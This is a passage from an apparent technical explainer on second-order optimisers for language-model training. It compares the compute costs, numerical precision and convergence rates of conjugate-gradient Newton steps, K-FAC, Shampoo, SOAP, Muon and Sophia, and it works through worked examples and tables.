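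Although one Hessian-vector product takes little compute, the full Hessian of the 150-million-parameter model would require 150 million of them, one per column.

### From products to a Newton step

The conjugate gradient method uses Hessian-vector products to solve $Hs = -g$ for the Newton step $s$. It minimises the quadratic model along one direction at a time, starting with $-g$, and each move requires one product. The next direction combines the model's new gradient with the previous direction, in proportions that make $p_i^\top H p_j = 0$ for any two different directions $p_i$ and $p_j$. A move along the new direction therefore doesn't undo the progress along the earlier ones. The method stores only about four vectors of length $n$.

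In exact arithmetic it finishes after at most $n$ products, but an approximate solution usually takes far fewer. If $H$ has condition number $\kappa$, the remaining error after $m$ products is at most

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^m$$

times the initial error, if each direction counts in proportion to the square root of its curvature. Reducing the error to a fraction $\omega$ therefore takes about $\tfrac12\sqrt\kappa\,\ln(2/\omega)$ products:

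| Condition number | Products for an error of 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 265 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,650 |

This is an upper bound. A few large eigenvalues far from the rest add only about one product each, so the method can need far fewer products than the bound when the other eigenvalues lie close together. The language-model spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured is less favourable, because its eigenvalues span a factor of more than a million with no gap.

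Damping makes the linear system easier to solve but changes the resulting step. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, damping of 0.01 lowers the condition number to about 100, so 27 matrix-vector products are enough. But along a direction with curvature $10^{-6}$, the damped step removes only 0.01 per cent of the error.

The method also assumes positive curvature. Cai, Huang and colleagues found persistent negative curvature in all their pretraining runs of language models with up to 787 million parameters. This is another reason to use the Gauss–Newton matrix.

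Stopping the inner solver early also limits the outer rate. Suppose it leaves a residual $Hs + g$ of length at most $\omega_k\|g_k\|$ at outer step $k$. By Taylor's theorem, the new gradient is that residual plus a term proportional to the squared step length, so near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian

$$\|g_{k+1}\| \le \omega_k\|g_k\| + C\|g_k\|^2.$$

Dembo, Eisenstat and Steihaug showed in 1982 that a fixed $\omega$ gives linear convergence and that letting $\omega_k$ tend to zero gives superlinear convergence. Quadratic convergence requires $\omega_k$ to shrink in proportion to the gradient.

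Each step of quadratic convergence then needs more products than the last. Suppose $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and the bound above gives a rough count of the products needed for a given residual. Reducing the gradient from 0.1 to $10^{-8}$ in three quadratic steps requires tolerances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001, which take about 150, 265 and 495 products, or 910 in total. Seven linear steps with the tolerance fixed at 0.1 achieve the same reduction in about 1,050. Doubling the number of correct digits roughly doubles the number of products needed, so even quadratic convergence gains digits at a roughly constant rate per product.

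### Hessian-free optimisation

James Martens brought this approach to deep learning in 2010 as Hessian-free optimisation. He used conjugate gradients with Gauss–Newton products and damping to train deep autoencoders, which gradient descent had struggled with. A year later, Martens and Sutskever extended the method to recurrent networks. Starting each inner solve with information from the previous one helped in practice.

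In 2013 Sutskever, Martens, Dahl and Hinton showed that gradient descent with carefully tuned momentum and a good initialisation could reach results on these problems that had previously required Hessian-free optimisation. The theory for quadratic losses makes this plausible. With ideal settings, the number of steps momentum needs grows as $\sqrt\kappa$, as it does for conjugate gradients. At $\kappa = 10{,}000$, momentum needs about 115 gradients per correct digit in the long run. Conjugate gradients need about as many matrix-vector products, each taking as much compute as three gradients, but they need no tuning and can exploit clusters of eigenvalues.

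Abreu and colleagues revived the idea for language models, with Muon as the inner solver instead of conjugate gradients. They too found that starting each solve from the previous one's result helped. In their largest experiments, each outer step used 240 million tokens, split into inner batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each outer step therefore contained about 1,800 inner steps, which had to run one after another.

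### Two small matrices instead of one large one

Shampoo and SOAP keep a compact curvature estimate for each weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters, so its exact curvature block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries and takes up 1.1 petabytes. In a Kronecker approximation, each entry of that block is the product of one entry from a matrix $A$ and one from a matrix $B$. Both are 4,096 by 4,096, so together they have about 34 million entries and take up 134 MB, which is smaller than the exact block by a factor of 8.4 million.

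The structure also makes the inverse cheap. If $\Gamma$ is the gradient written as a matrix, multiplying it by the inverse of the whole approximate block gives

$$A^{-1}\,\Gamma\,B^{-1}.$$

The optimiser only has to invert the two small matrices. Shampoo uses inverse roots instead of plain inverses, but the same shortcut applies.

The saving is smaller for elongated matrices because one of the two factors becomes large. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained at NVIDIA with weight matrices of 4,096 by 21,504. The two factors for such a matrix have 5.4 times as many entries as the matrix itself. SOAP stores both factors and their eigenvectors, which take up 3.8 GB in single precision, compared with 1.4 GB for everything AdamW-style training stores for the same weights. Muon stores no curvature factors and only one running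 average, so it uses less memory than AdamW.

Implementations often cut large weight matrices into square blocks and give each block its own pair of factors. This limits the factors to twice as many entries as the weight matrix, whatever its shape, but discards the correlations between blocks.

### Matrix roots and how often to refresh them

Computing an inverse root usually starts with an eigendecomposition, which takes compute that grows with the cube of the matrix's size. According to *DASH* (2026), blocks also reduce the compute for each decomposition from order $n^3$ to order $b^3$, where $n$ is the full size and $b$ the block size. Cutting a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix into sixteen 1,024-by-1,024 blocks divides the compute per decomposition by 64 but requires sixteen times as many decompositions, so the total falls by a factor of four. The usual implementation processes the blocks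 one after another, which leaves much of an accelerator idle. *DASH* processes them in batches and replaces the eigendecomposition with iterations built from matrix multiplications, which accelerators do very quickly.

Computing the roots less often also saves time. A version of Shampoo won part of AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, while recomputing its inverse roots only every 100 steps. In *Purifying Shampoo*, Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025) say that recomputing them at every step would take a prohibitive amount of computation. They also found that the old roots give steps of the wrong size. With a 100-step refresh, Shampoo did worse than AdamW at every setting they tried on two image networks, unless it took the size of each layer's step from Adam. Correcting the eigenvalues at every step made this unnecessary, even with the eigenvectors still refreshed only every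 100 steps. They also propose refreshing each factor's eigenvectors only when the old ones no longer fit that factor well enough.

Outdated curvature estimates can cause more instability in larger models. The reference version of SOAP refreshes its eigenvectors about every ten steps and leaves the latest gradient out of the calculation. When Khona and colleagues trained a 621-million-parameter model this way on batches of 12.5 million tokens, the loss spiked early in training but eventually settled. An 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Refreshing at every step solved the problem only when they also included the current gradient. They refreshed the eigenvectors with a QR decomposition, which updates the previous ones instead of computing them from scratch.

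Even a simple curvature estimate can take more time than expected from its operation count. Sophia, an optimiser that estimates only the diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix, needs about 50 per cent more operations on a step that refreshes the estimate. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that such a step takes 2.12 times as long as an AdamW step. Refreshing the estimate every ten steps therefore adds about 11 per cent to training time, though it adds only 5 per cent to the number of operations.

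### Moving matrices between devices

Large models are spread over many accelerators. Adam updates each parameter separately, so engineers can split a weight matrix anywhere and have each device update its own piece. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon, however, need the whole matrix to compute an update.

Khona and colleagues describe two ways to handle a matrix split across several devices. Every device can collect the whole matrix and repeat the same calculation, which suits small layers, or the devices can divide the calculation and combine their partial results at every iteration, which suits large layers. Treating each device's piece as a separate matrix takes fewer resources but changes the update.

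Each device stores the optimiser's memory for a set of whole matrices, which are assigned in order of size so that every device holds roughly the same amount. Each device updates its own matrices and sends the new weights to the others during the next forward pass. This keeps the calculation exact, and most of the communication time overlaps with computation.

The delays from conjugate gradients are harder to hide. When devices split a batch, they must sum a gradient-sized vector for each Hessian-vector product before starting the next. For 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that vector is 14 GB, and a solve with 265 products requires 265 of these exchanges in sequence.

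### The price of a Muon step

Muon avoids eigendecompositions. It replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix by a nearby orthogonal matrix, which it approximates with five Newton–Schulz iterations. Each iteration consists of three matrix multiplications. For a matrix with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, where $p \le q$, the five iterations take

$$20\,p^2q + 10\,p^3$$

operations. Computing the gradient of the same matrix takes about $6pqT$ operations for a batch of $T$ tokens. For a square matrix the ratio is $5p/T$, so the overhead shrinks as the batch grows. With $p = 4{,}096$ it is 2 per cent for a million tokens and 16 per cent for 131,072.

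Relative overhead is higher in mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. If the model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes about 3 per cent of the batch, and the relative overhead for its matrices is 32 times higher.

Estimates based on measured running times fall in a similar range. In *Gram Newton-Schulz*, Zhang, Amsel and colleagues (2026) estimate that the optimiser takes about 2 per cent of training time when pretraining Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with batches of 67 million tokens. Their estimate is 17 per cent for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with batches of 131,072 tokens. The lower figure assumes that most of the optimiser's work runs while other devices are still computing gradients.

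Their method reduces the computation in Newton–Schulz by iterating on the smaller square matrix $XX^\top$ instead of the rectangular $X$, much as Gram–Gauss–Newton works with $JJ^\top$. Specialised code also computes only half of each symmetric product and copies the rest. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the number of operations falls by 58 per cent. In practice, the orthogonalisation step takes 40 to 50 per cent less time, and model quality hardly changes. Halving the time for this step shortens the whole run by about 8 per cent in the fine-tuning example and 1 per cent in the pretraining one.

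### What low precision does to curvature

Most training arithmetic uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by up to 0.8 per cent, compared with about 0.00001 per cent in single precision. Gradient descent tolerates the resulting rounding errors fairly well, but second-order methods magnify them in flat directions, just as they magnify mini-batch noise.

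Rounding errors can grow quickly in the Gram version of Newton–Schulz. The eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ cannot be negative in exact arithmetic, but rounding can turn a zero into a small negative number. The iteration computes an inverse square root, which has no real value for a negative number. In one test by Zhang, Amsel and colleagues, the most negative eigenvalue was about $-0.0004$. With the coefficients they use, four iterations turn it into $-0.026$, $-0.44$, $-12$ and then about $-121{,}000$, which is beyond the range of float16. They fix the problem by recomputing $XX^\top$ after the second iteration, before the negative eigenvalue grows large, but this restart reduces the possible saving.

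Muon can use an approximate result because it only needs the singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) to be close to one. A Newton step needs more precision, because a large condition number magnifies rounding errors in the solve. At a condition number of one million, a single-precision solve may have only one correct digit, and in bfloat16 even a condition number of a few hundred can make the answer useless. With conjugate gradients, rounding errors also make the search directions gradually lose conjugacy, so the method needs extra iterations.

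Matrix optimisers face a milder version of this limit. Khona and colleagues note that gradient matrices in larger models have more very small singular values, many of them below the rounding error. Amplifying those values only adds noise. One remedy is to improve the conditioning of the factors. The KL version of SOAP, which they recommend, reduces each factor's condition number to the square root of its usual value, for example from $10^8$ to $10^4$.

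### When does a curvature step pay for itself?

The costs can be combined into a simple rule. Let an ordinary first-order step cost 1. If a curvature method adds $u$ to every step and spends a further $R$ on a refresh every $F$ steps, its average step costs

$$c = 1 + u + \frac{R}{F}.$$

The method saves time only if each of its steps replaces more than $c$ first-order steps. For a Newton step computed by conjugate gradients, $u$ is about three times the number of curvature-vector products, if those products use the same batch as the gradient.

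| Method | First-order steps that one step must replace |
|---|---|
| Muon, pretraining with very large batches | 1.02 |
| Sophia, refreshed every ten steps | 1.11 |
| Muon, fine-tuning with small batches | 1.2 |
| Sophia, refreshed at every step | 2.12 |
| Newton, 27 products | 82 |
| Newton, 265 products | about 800 |
| Newton, dense solve, 150 million parameters | over a billion |

The last row assumes a batch of one million tokens. Abreu and colleagues report that their Gauss–Newton training was about 1.5 times slower than standard training. They tuned their code to find the fewest steps possible, not to save time.

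The answer also depends on which machines' time is counted. Ma and colleagues move the curvature estimate to idle machines that normally serve a finished model to its users. At each training step, these machines run 1,024 forward passes with slightly perturbed weights. The training machine hardly slows down, so the method easily saves at least as much time there as it adds, but total computation rises.

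The most effective way to reduce the compute of Newton-type methods is to calculate the Hessian-vector products on a smaller batch than the gradient, since noise in the Hessian does less harm than noise in the gradient. With a tenth of the batch, 27 products add the compute of about 8 first-order steps instead of 81, so each Newton step has to replace only nine first-order steps. But to keep the quadratic rate, both the Hessian sample and the number of products have to grow at every step, so the number of first-order steps that each Newton step must replace keeps rising as training approaches the minimum.

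## What do Shampoo, SOAP and Muon compute, and what rate can that give?

Second-order optimisers reduce the computation per step by leaving out most of the Hessian, and how fast they can converge depends on which parts they keep. K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat each weight matrix separately, so they ignore the curvature that links one layer to another. Sophia ignores the curvature that links any two parameters.

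### K-FAC

A layer multiplies its input vector $z$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the output $Wz$. That example's gradient for $W$ is the matrix $\delta z^\top$, and the batch gradient $\Gamma$ is the average of these matrices. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse published in 2015, keeps running averages of two smaller matrices:

$$A = \text{average of } \delta\delta^\top, \qquad B = \text{average of } zz^\top.$$

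Du and Su (2026), in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer*, write its update in the form

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,A^{-1}\,\Gamma\,B^{-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When computing $A$, K-FAC draws the targets at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. With cross-entropy, averaging $\delta\delta^\top$ over such targets gives the exact Gauss–Newton curvature of the layer's output for each example.

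The error arises because the exact curvature block is an average of products, while K-FAC averages $A$ and $B$ separately and then multiplies the averages. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its output curvature and squared input are both 1 for half the examples and both 9 for the other half. The exact curvature is $(1 + 81)/2 = 41$, but K-FAC's estimate is $5 \times 5 = 25$.

### Shampoo and SOAP

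Shampoo builds its factors from the gradient matrix alone. In the simplified form that Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026) give in *Clarifying Shampoo*, the factors are

$$C \leftarrow \beta C + (1-\beta)\,\Gamma\Gamma^\top, \qquad D \leftarrow \beta D + (1-\beta)\,\Gamma^\top\Gamma,$$

and the update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(C+\varepsilon I)^{-p}\;\bar\Gamma\;(D+\varepsilon I)^{-p}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant just below one that sets how slowly the weight on old gradients decays, $\bar\Gamma$ is a running average of the gradients, and $\varepsilon$ is a small damping constant. $C$ measures how the rows of the gradient vary together, and $D$ does the same for the columns. The original 2018 version used $p = 1/4$ and summed the past gradients instead of averaging them. Many current versions use $p = 1/2$.

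Neither $p = 1/2$ nor $p = 1/4$ gives a full inverse. Let $g$ be the gradient written as a vector. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* shows that the Kronecker product of $C$ and $D$ is, up to scale, one step of the power iteration that finds the best Kronecker approximation to the average of $gg^\top$. Setting $p = 1$ would therefore approximately invert that average. With $p = 1/2$, Shampoo applies an approximate inverse square root of the average, as Adam does entry by entry, and $p = 1/4$ gives a still weaker correction.

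SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates that Shampoo's factors define. Let the columns of $Q_C$ and $Q_D$ be the eigenvectors of $C$ and $D$. SOAP rotates the gradient to $\Gamma' = Q_C^\top\Gamma Q_D$, keeps a running average $V$ of the squares of its entries, and updates

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,Q_C\left[\frac{\bar\Gamma'}{\sqrt V+\varepsilon}\right]Q_D^\top,$$

where $\bar\Gamma' = Q_C^\top\bar\Gamma Q_D$, and the square root and division act on each entry separately. Shampoo scales each entry of the rotated gradient by a row factor times a column factor, whereas SOAP gives each entry its own scale.

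### Muon and Sophia

Muon stores only the averaged gradient. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition $\bar\Gamma = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to one:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top.$$

In practice it approximates $UV^\top$ with five Newton–Schulz iterations. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives the usual version, which starts from $X_0 = \bar\Gamma/\|\bar\Gamma\|_F$, with the square root of the sum of squared entries as the norm, and repeats

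$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X.$$

Each iteration leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged and turns a singular value $s$ into $3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$. These coefficients raise small singular values quickly, but the values don't converge to 1. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one iteration turns a singular value of 1 into 0.701. Once a value is between 0.68 and 1.20, further iterations keep it there.

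Sophia works on individual parameters. With $m_i$ the averaged gradient of parameter $i$ and $h_i$ an estimate of the corresponding diagonal entry of the Gauss–Newton matrix, its rule is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\max(\gamma h_i,\varepsilon)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant and "clip" limits the ratio to between $-1$ and $1$. Sophia divides by the curvature itself, not by its square root, and the clipping prevents very long steps where the curvature is tiny.

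### One gradient through each method

Take a two-by-two weight matrix with gradient

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ has singular values 3 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$, so $\Gamma\Gamma^\top$ and $\Gamma^\top\Gamma$ both have eigenvalues 9 and 1 along those directions. Without averaging or damping, Shampoo with $p = 1/4$ multiplies the part along $(1,1)$ by $9^{-1/4}$ twice, which reduces its singular value from 3 to 1. The singular value along $(1,-1)$ stays at 1, so the update is the identity matrix, the same as exact Muon's.

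| Method | Update along $(1,1)$ | Update along $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 | 1 |
| Adam | 2 | 0 |
| Shampoo, $p = 1/4$ | 1 | 1 |
| Shampoo, $p = 1/2$ | 0.33 | 1 |
| SOAP | 1 | 1 |
| Muon, exact | 1 | 1 |
| Muon, five iterations | 0.75 | 1.13 |

Adam divides each gradient entry by its own size, which produces a matrix of ones with no component along $(1,-1)$. Shampoo with $p = 1/2$ takes the longer step in the direction where the gradient is smaller.

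When successive gradients differ, averaging shortens Shampoo's steps but not exact Muon's. Suppose the next batch gives the same gradient, except that the off-diagonal 1 becomes $-1$, and both methods weight the two batches equally. The averaged gradient $\bar\Gamma$ is then twice the identity, so exact Muon's update is again the identity. The off-diagonal parts cancel in $\bar\Gamma$ but still contribute to Shampoo's factors, which are both $5I$. With $p = 1/4$, Shampoo's update is $2/\sqrt5 \approx 0.89$ times the identity. If the off-diagonal entries were $4$ and $-4$, Shampoo's update would be 0.45 times the identity, while Muon's would stay the same.

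### What each method keeps

| Method | Source of the scaling | Power applied | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | Gauss–Newton matrix, two factors per layer | full inverse | links between layers, links between the factors |
| Sophia | diagonal of the Gauss–Newton matrix | full inverse | every link between parameters |
| Shampoo | products of gradients, two factors per layer | inverse root | links between layers, the curvature itself |
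| SOAP | squared gradients in Shampoo's coordinates | inverse square root | links between layers, the curvature itself |
| Muon | the averaged gradient | none | any stored estimate of curvature |

All except Muon also save work by reusing old estimates.

Shampoo and SOAP compute their gradient products with the true targets, so the products depend on the residuals as well as the curvature. For a one-weight model $wz$ with loss $\tfrac12(wz - y)^2$, the curvature is $z^2$, but the squared gradient is $z^2$ times the squared residual. Doubling the residuals therefore quadruples the squared gradients without changing the curvature, and on a perfect fit the squared gradients are zero while the curvature is still $z^2$.

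### The Dennis–Moré condition

The first section showed that a fixed preconditioner generally gives linear convergence. If the preconditioner $P_k$ and the learning rate $\eta_k$ change during training, each step near a minimum with Hessian $H$ multiplies the error by about $I - \eta_k P_k H$. Convergence is superlinear if this matrix tends to zero along the directions the method uses.

Dennis and Moré (1974), in *A Characterization of Superlinear Convergence and Its Application to Quasi-Newton Methods*, found the exact requirement. Let $\hat H_k = (\eta_k P_k)^{-1}$ be the matrix the method uses in place of the Hessian, and let $s_k$ be its step. If the iterates converge to a point where the Hessian is continuous and invertible, they converge superlinearly to a point of zero gradient if and only if

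$$\frac{\|(\hat H_k - H)\,s_k\|}{\|s_k\|} \to 0.$$

The step satisfies $\hat H_k s_k = -g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient. Near the minimum, the next gradient is about $g_k + Hs_k$, so the numerator is approximately the length of the next gradient, which is comparable to the next error. In a superlinear run, the step length approaches the current error. The ratio therefore tends to zero exactly when each error becomes negligible compared with the one before.

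The estimate need not converge to the Hessian. Dennis and Moré cite an example by Powell in which the Davidon–Fletcher–Powell method, a relative of BFGS, converges superlinearly although its matrix converges to a different limit. They also show that if a curvature estimate satisfies the condition at full step length, multiplying the steps by $\eta_k$ preserves superlinear convergence only if $\eta_k$ tends to one. Language-model training usually lowers the learning rate towards zero instead.

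### Which methods meet it?

K-FAC can meet the condition for a single linear layer with squared error. Its curvature matrix is then exact, so one full step without damping reaches the minimum. The matrix is no longer exact when inputs and output curvatures are correlated. In the example with true curvature 41 and estimate 25, a full step multiplies the error by $1 - 41/25 = -0.64$.

Ignoring the links between layers also costs the fast rate. On the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, K-FAC's treatment corresponds to scaling $a$ by $1/b^2$ and $b$ by $1/a^2$. The residual $r = ab - 1$ then becomes

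$$(1-2\eta)\,r + \frac{\eta^2 r^2}{1+r}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, each weight's update corrects the whole error, so together they overshoot and a small residual mostly changes sign. With $\eta = 1/2$, the linear term vanishes and convergence is quadratic. In a real network, the layers' corrections overlap by different amounts from one residual to another, so no single learning rate removes the linear term for all the residuals.

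Sophia has the same difficulty between individual parameters. Suppose two parameters each have curvature 1 and the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is 0.9. Dividing by the diagonal then changes nothing, so with $\eta = \gamma = 1$ a full step multiplies the error by 0.9 in one direction and by $-0.9$ in the other. Convergence is therefore linear even near the minimum, where the clipping no longer acts.

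Shampoo and SOAP fail to reach quadratic convergence for a different reason, which is that their matrices do not approach the curvature. With full-batch gradients, $C$ and $D$ shrink along with the gradient. In one dimension with curvature $h$, both the gradient and its recent typical size are proportional to $h$. When Shampoo with $p = 1/4$ or SOAP divides the gradient by this size, the curvature cancels and leaves a step of roughly $\eta$. Once $C$ and $D$ fall far below $\varepsilon$, Shampoo's preconditioner becomes a multiple of the identity, and the method turns into gradient descent with momentum. With mini-batches, $C$ and $D$ settle at a level set by the noise. The preconditioner is then nearly fixed, and convergence is linear down to the noise floor.

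Shampoo with $p = 1/2$ would take longer steps as the gradient shrinks, so implementations usually take the length of each layer's step from Adam. The length then again depends on something other than curvature. Outdated curvature estimates have less effect on the type of convergence rate, because the Hessian hardly changes near a minimum. A method that recomputed an exact Hessian every 100 steps could still converge superlinearly, though not quadratically.

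### Muon's approach follows the learning rate

Every nonzero singular value of an exact Muon step equals the learning rate $\eta$, however small the gradient. Superlinear convergence would require the step to match the remaining error almost exactly. The error matrix would therefore need nearly equal singular values, and $\eta$ would have to track their size, which is unknown during training.

For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12w^2$, Muon without momentum moves $w$ by $\eta$ towards zero at each step. The table compares three schedules for $\eta$, starting from $w = 1$.

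| Step | $\eta = 0.3$ throughout | $\eta$ starts at 0.6 and halves | $\eta$ starts at 0.3 and halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.475 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.025 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.0125 | 0.419 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.00625 | 0.409 |

With a constant learning rate, the weight ends up alternating between 0.1 and $-0.2$. Halving the rate after every step gives linear convergence if the first step is long enough. A first step of 0.3 is too short, because the steps then add up to only 0.6 and the weight stops at 0.4. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the curvature 100 times larger but changes nothing in the table.

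Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) found the same behaviour in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, where they trained two matrices so that their product equals a target matrix. Once the matrices are aligned with each other and the target, each singular value moves by a fixed amount per step, and the problem separates into one-dimensional ones like the example. Halving the learning rate at every step then gives linear convergence. No schedule fixed in advance can converge faster than this for all starting points in an interval. In one dimension, $k$ steps of preset length, each forwards or backwards, lead to at most $2^k$ end points, so the worst remaining error can't fall faster than $2^{-k}$.

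Fixed-length steps also have advantages. Rhee and colleagues show that Muon does not diverge on this problem even when the learning rate exceeds the $2/\lambda$ threshold of gradient descent. It also avoids the long delays near saddles, because its steps don't shrink when the gradient does. It can still get stuck near the origin if the two matrices start badly misaligned and the learning rate is too large, because the weights then jump back and forth across the saddle.

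On the loss $\tfrac12\|W\|_F^2$, Muon with an exact $UV^\top$ moves every singular value of $W$ by $\eta$ at each step, so with a constant learning rate it can reach zero only if they are all multiples of $\eta$. *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (Gonon, Muşat and Boumal, 2026) reports that errors in approximating $UV^\top$ can help Muon reach better points and perform better in a limited number of steps.

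Very close to a minimum, practical Muon stops taking fixed-length steps. Implementations add a constant of about $10^{-7}$ to the norm before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. When the gradient is far smaller than this, the division merely multiplies it by $10^7$, and the five iterations multiply it by a further $3.4445^5 \approx 485$. Muon is then gradient descent with momentum. Beretti, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer*, prove that with suitable settings its error shrinks per step by a factor arbitrarily close to

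$$\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the Hessian. They prove the same rate for Adam and show that neither method can do better in general with these settings.

Normal training does not reach this regime. It begins only when the gradient is below about $10^{-10}$, and the theorem needs a learning rate small enough to offset the multiplication. That rate is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ if the geometric mean of the largest and smallest curvatures is 1. Du and Su used a rate of 0.0036 for Muon on a small language model, which is about 17 million times larger. At such a rate, iterates near the minimum move away from it, and Muon goes back to steps set by the schedule.

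Mini-batches can also shift the point that Muon approaches. Suppose a single weight is fitted to the targets 0, 0 and 3 with squared error. The loss is lowest at their mean, 1. If each step uses one random target and only the sign of its gradient, the weight moves towards 0 twice as often as towards 3, so it settles near 0. Momentum or larger batches reduce this bias. *On MUON optimization* (2026) proves that practical Muon in general fails to converge to the minimum on skewed data of this kind.

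### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Most published guarantees for Muon concern how small the gradient becomes on average, not how fast the error shrinks near a minimum. The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers the version people use, with the tuned Newton–Schulz coefficients and weight decay. It assumes that the loss is bounded below, that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and that mini-batch noise has bounded variance. Over a run of $T$ steps, with settings that depend on $T$, the average length of the gradient is then at most of order

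$$T^{-1/4}.$$

Making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps. This rate is slower than linear, like the global bounds for trust regions and cubic regularisation. It matches the worst-case limit for noisy gradients from the section on mini-batch noise, which mini-batch gradient descent also achieves. The theorem shows that Muon is no worse than mini-batch gradient descent in the worst case, but it doesn't explain why Muon often trains faster. Earlier theorems that Wang and colleagues compare have the same power of $T$ in the general non-convex setting, and most cover exact orthogonalisation or standard coefficients instead of the tuned iteration.

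### Approximate curvature or a different norm?

Researchers disagree about whether Shampoo and Muon are second-order methods. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* supports the view that Shampoo approximates curvature. Across several datasets and architectures, the Kronecker product of $C$ and $D$ was close to the best possible Kronecker-product approximation of the average of $gg^\top$. This is stronger evidence of a link to Newton's method when that average is closer to the Gauss–Newton matrix.

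*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), by Bernstein and Newhouse, derives the same updates without any curvature. Steepest descent picks the step that best trades a linear decrease in the loss against the squared length of the step. With ordinary length, this gives gradient descent. With the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value, the method minimises

$$\langle \Gamma, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{c}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|_{\text{spectral}}^2,$$

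where the first term is the sum of the products of matching entries and $c$ is a positive constant. If the largest singular value of the step is $t$, the first term is lowest when all the others equal $t$ as well, which gives $\Delta W = -t\,UV^\top$. This is the direction of a Muon step, and also of a Shampoo step with $p = 1/4$ and no averaging. Bernstein and Newhouse therefore call steepest descent "squarely first-order". Their formula would make $t$ proportional to the sum of the gradient's singular values, so the steps would shrink near a minimum. Muon drops this factor.

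Turning off the averages removes a large part of Shampoo, however. Eschenhagen and colleagues put them back by writing the update as a corrected Muon step:

$$C^{-p}\,\bar\Gamma\,D^{-p} = \Big[C^{-p}(\bar\Gamma\bar\Gamma^\top)^{1/4}\Big]\;UV^\top\;\Big[(\bar\Gamma^\top\bar\Gamma)^{1/4}D^{-p}\Big].$$

In the two-by-two example, the brackets together give the factor 0.89. On one interpretation, Muon makes every update orthogonal, while Shampoo is meant to make updates orthogonal on average over time and batches.

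They tested these interpretations on a 320-million-parameter language model, recomputing Shampoo's factors at every step and using exact orthogonalisation for Muon. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The KL variant uses the inverse of each factor to compute the other.

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| KL-Shampoo, both factors | 24.95 |
| Shampoo, $p = 1/2$, hidden weight matrices only | 25.26 |
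| KL-Shampoo, input-side factor $D$ only | 25.42 |
| Shampoo, also on embeddings and output layer | 25.46 |
| Shampoo, also on one-dimensional parameters | 25.64 |
| Muon | 25.68 |
| KL-Shampoo, output-side factor $C$ only | 26.08 |

Extending Shampoo beyond the hidden matrices made it perform worse. In two image networks, Eschenhagen and colleagues also flattened each parameter matrix into a vector, which turns Shampoo into a version of Adam that uses the whole matrix of gradient products for that parameter matrix. This version performed worse than ordinary Shampoo, although it avoids the Kronecker approximation. They conclude that Shampoo should not be seen as an approximation to that larger matrix, or to related ones such as the Gauss–Newton matrix.

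The conclusion is stronger for the matrix of gradient products than for the Gauss–Newton matrix. The flattened version applied the inverse square root of gradient products computed with true targets, so it tested neither exact Gauss–Newton curvature nor its full inverse. Even when a matrix approximates curvature well, the optimiser may work for another reason.

Accurate orthogonalisation doesn't fully explain how much progress an optimiser makes per step. Frans (2025), in *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, found that Muon brought the singular values of its updates very close to one, while SOAP left them spread over a factor of two to three. Yet SOAP made more progress per step in a comparison with tuned hyperparameters. Frans attributes this to SOAP, unlike Muon, dividing by the typical size of past gradients. Adding this step to Muon helped almost as much as switching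 from Adam to Muon.

Frans leaves open whether this division works by reducing mini-batch noise or by damping oscillations over time. Noise reduction can't be the only reason. Eschenhagen and colleagues trained on a small image dataset with full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise, and Shampoo without momentum still converged faster than plain spectral descent.

### Newton–Muon

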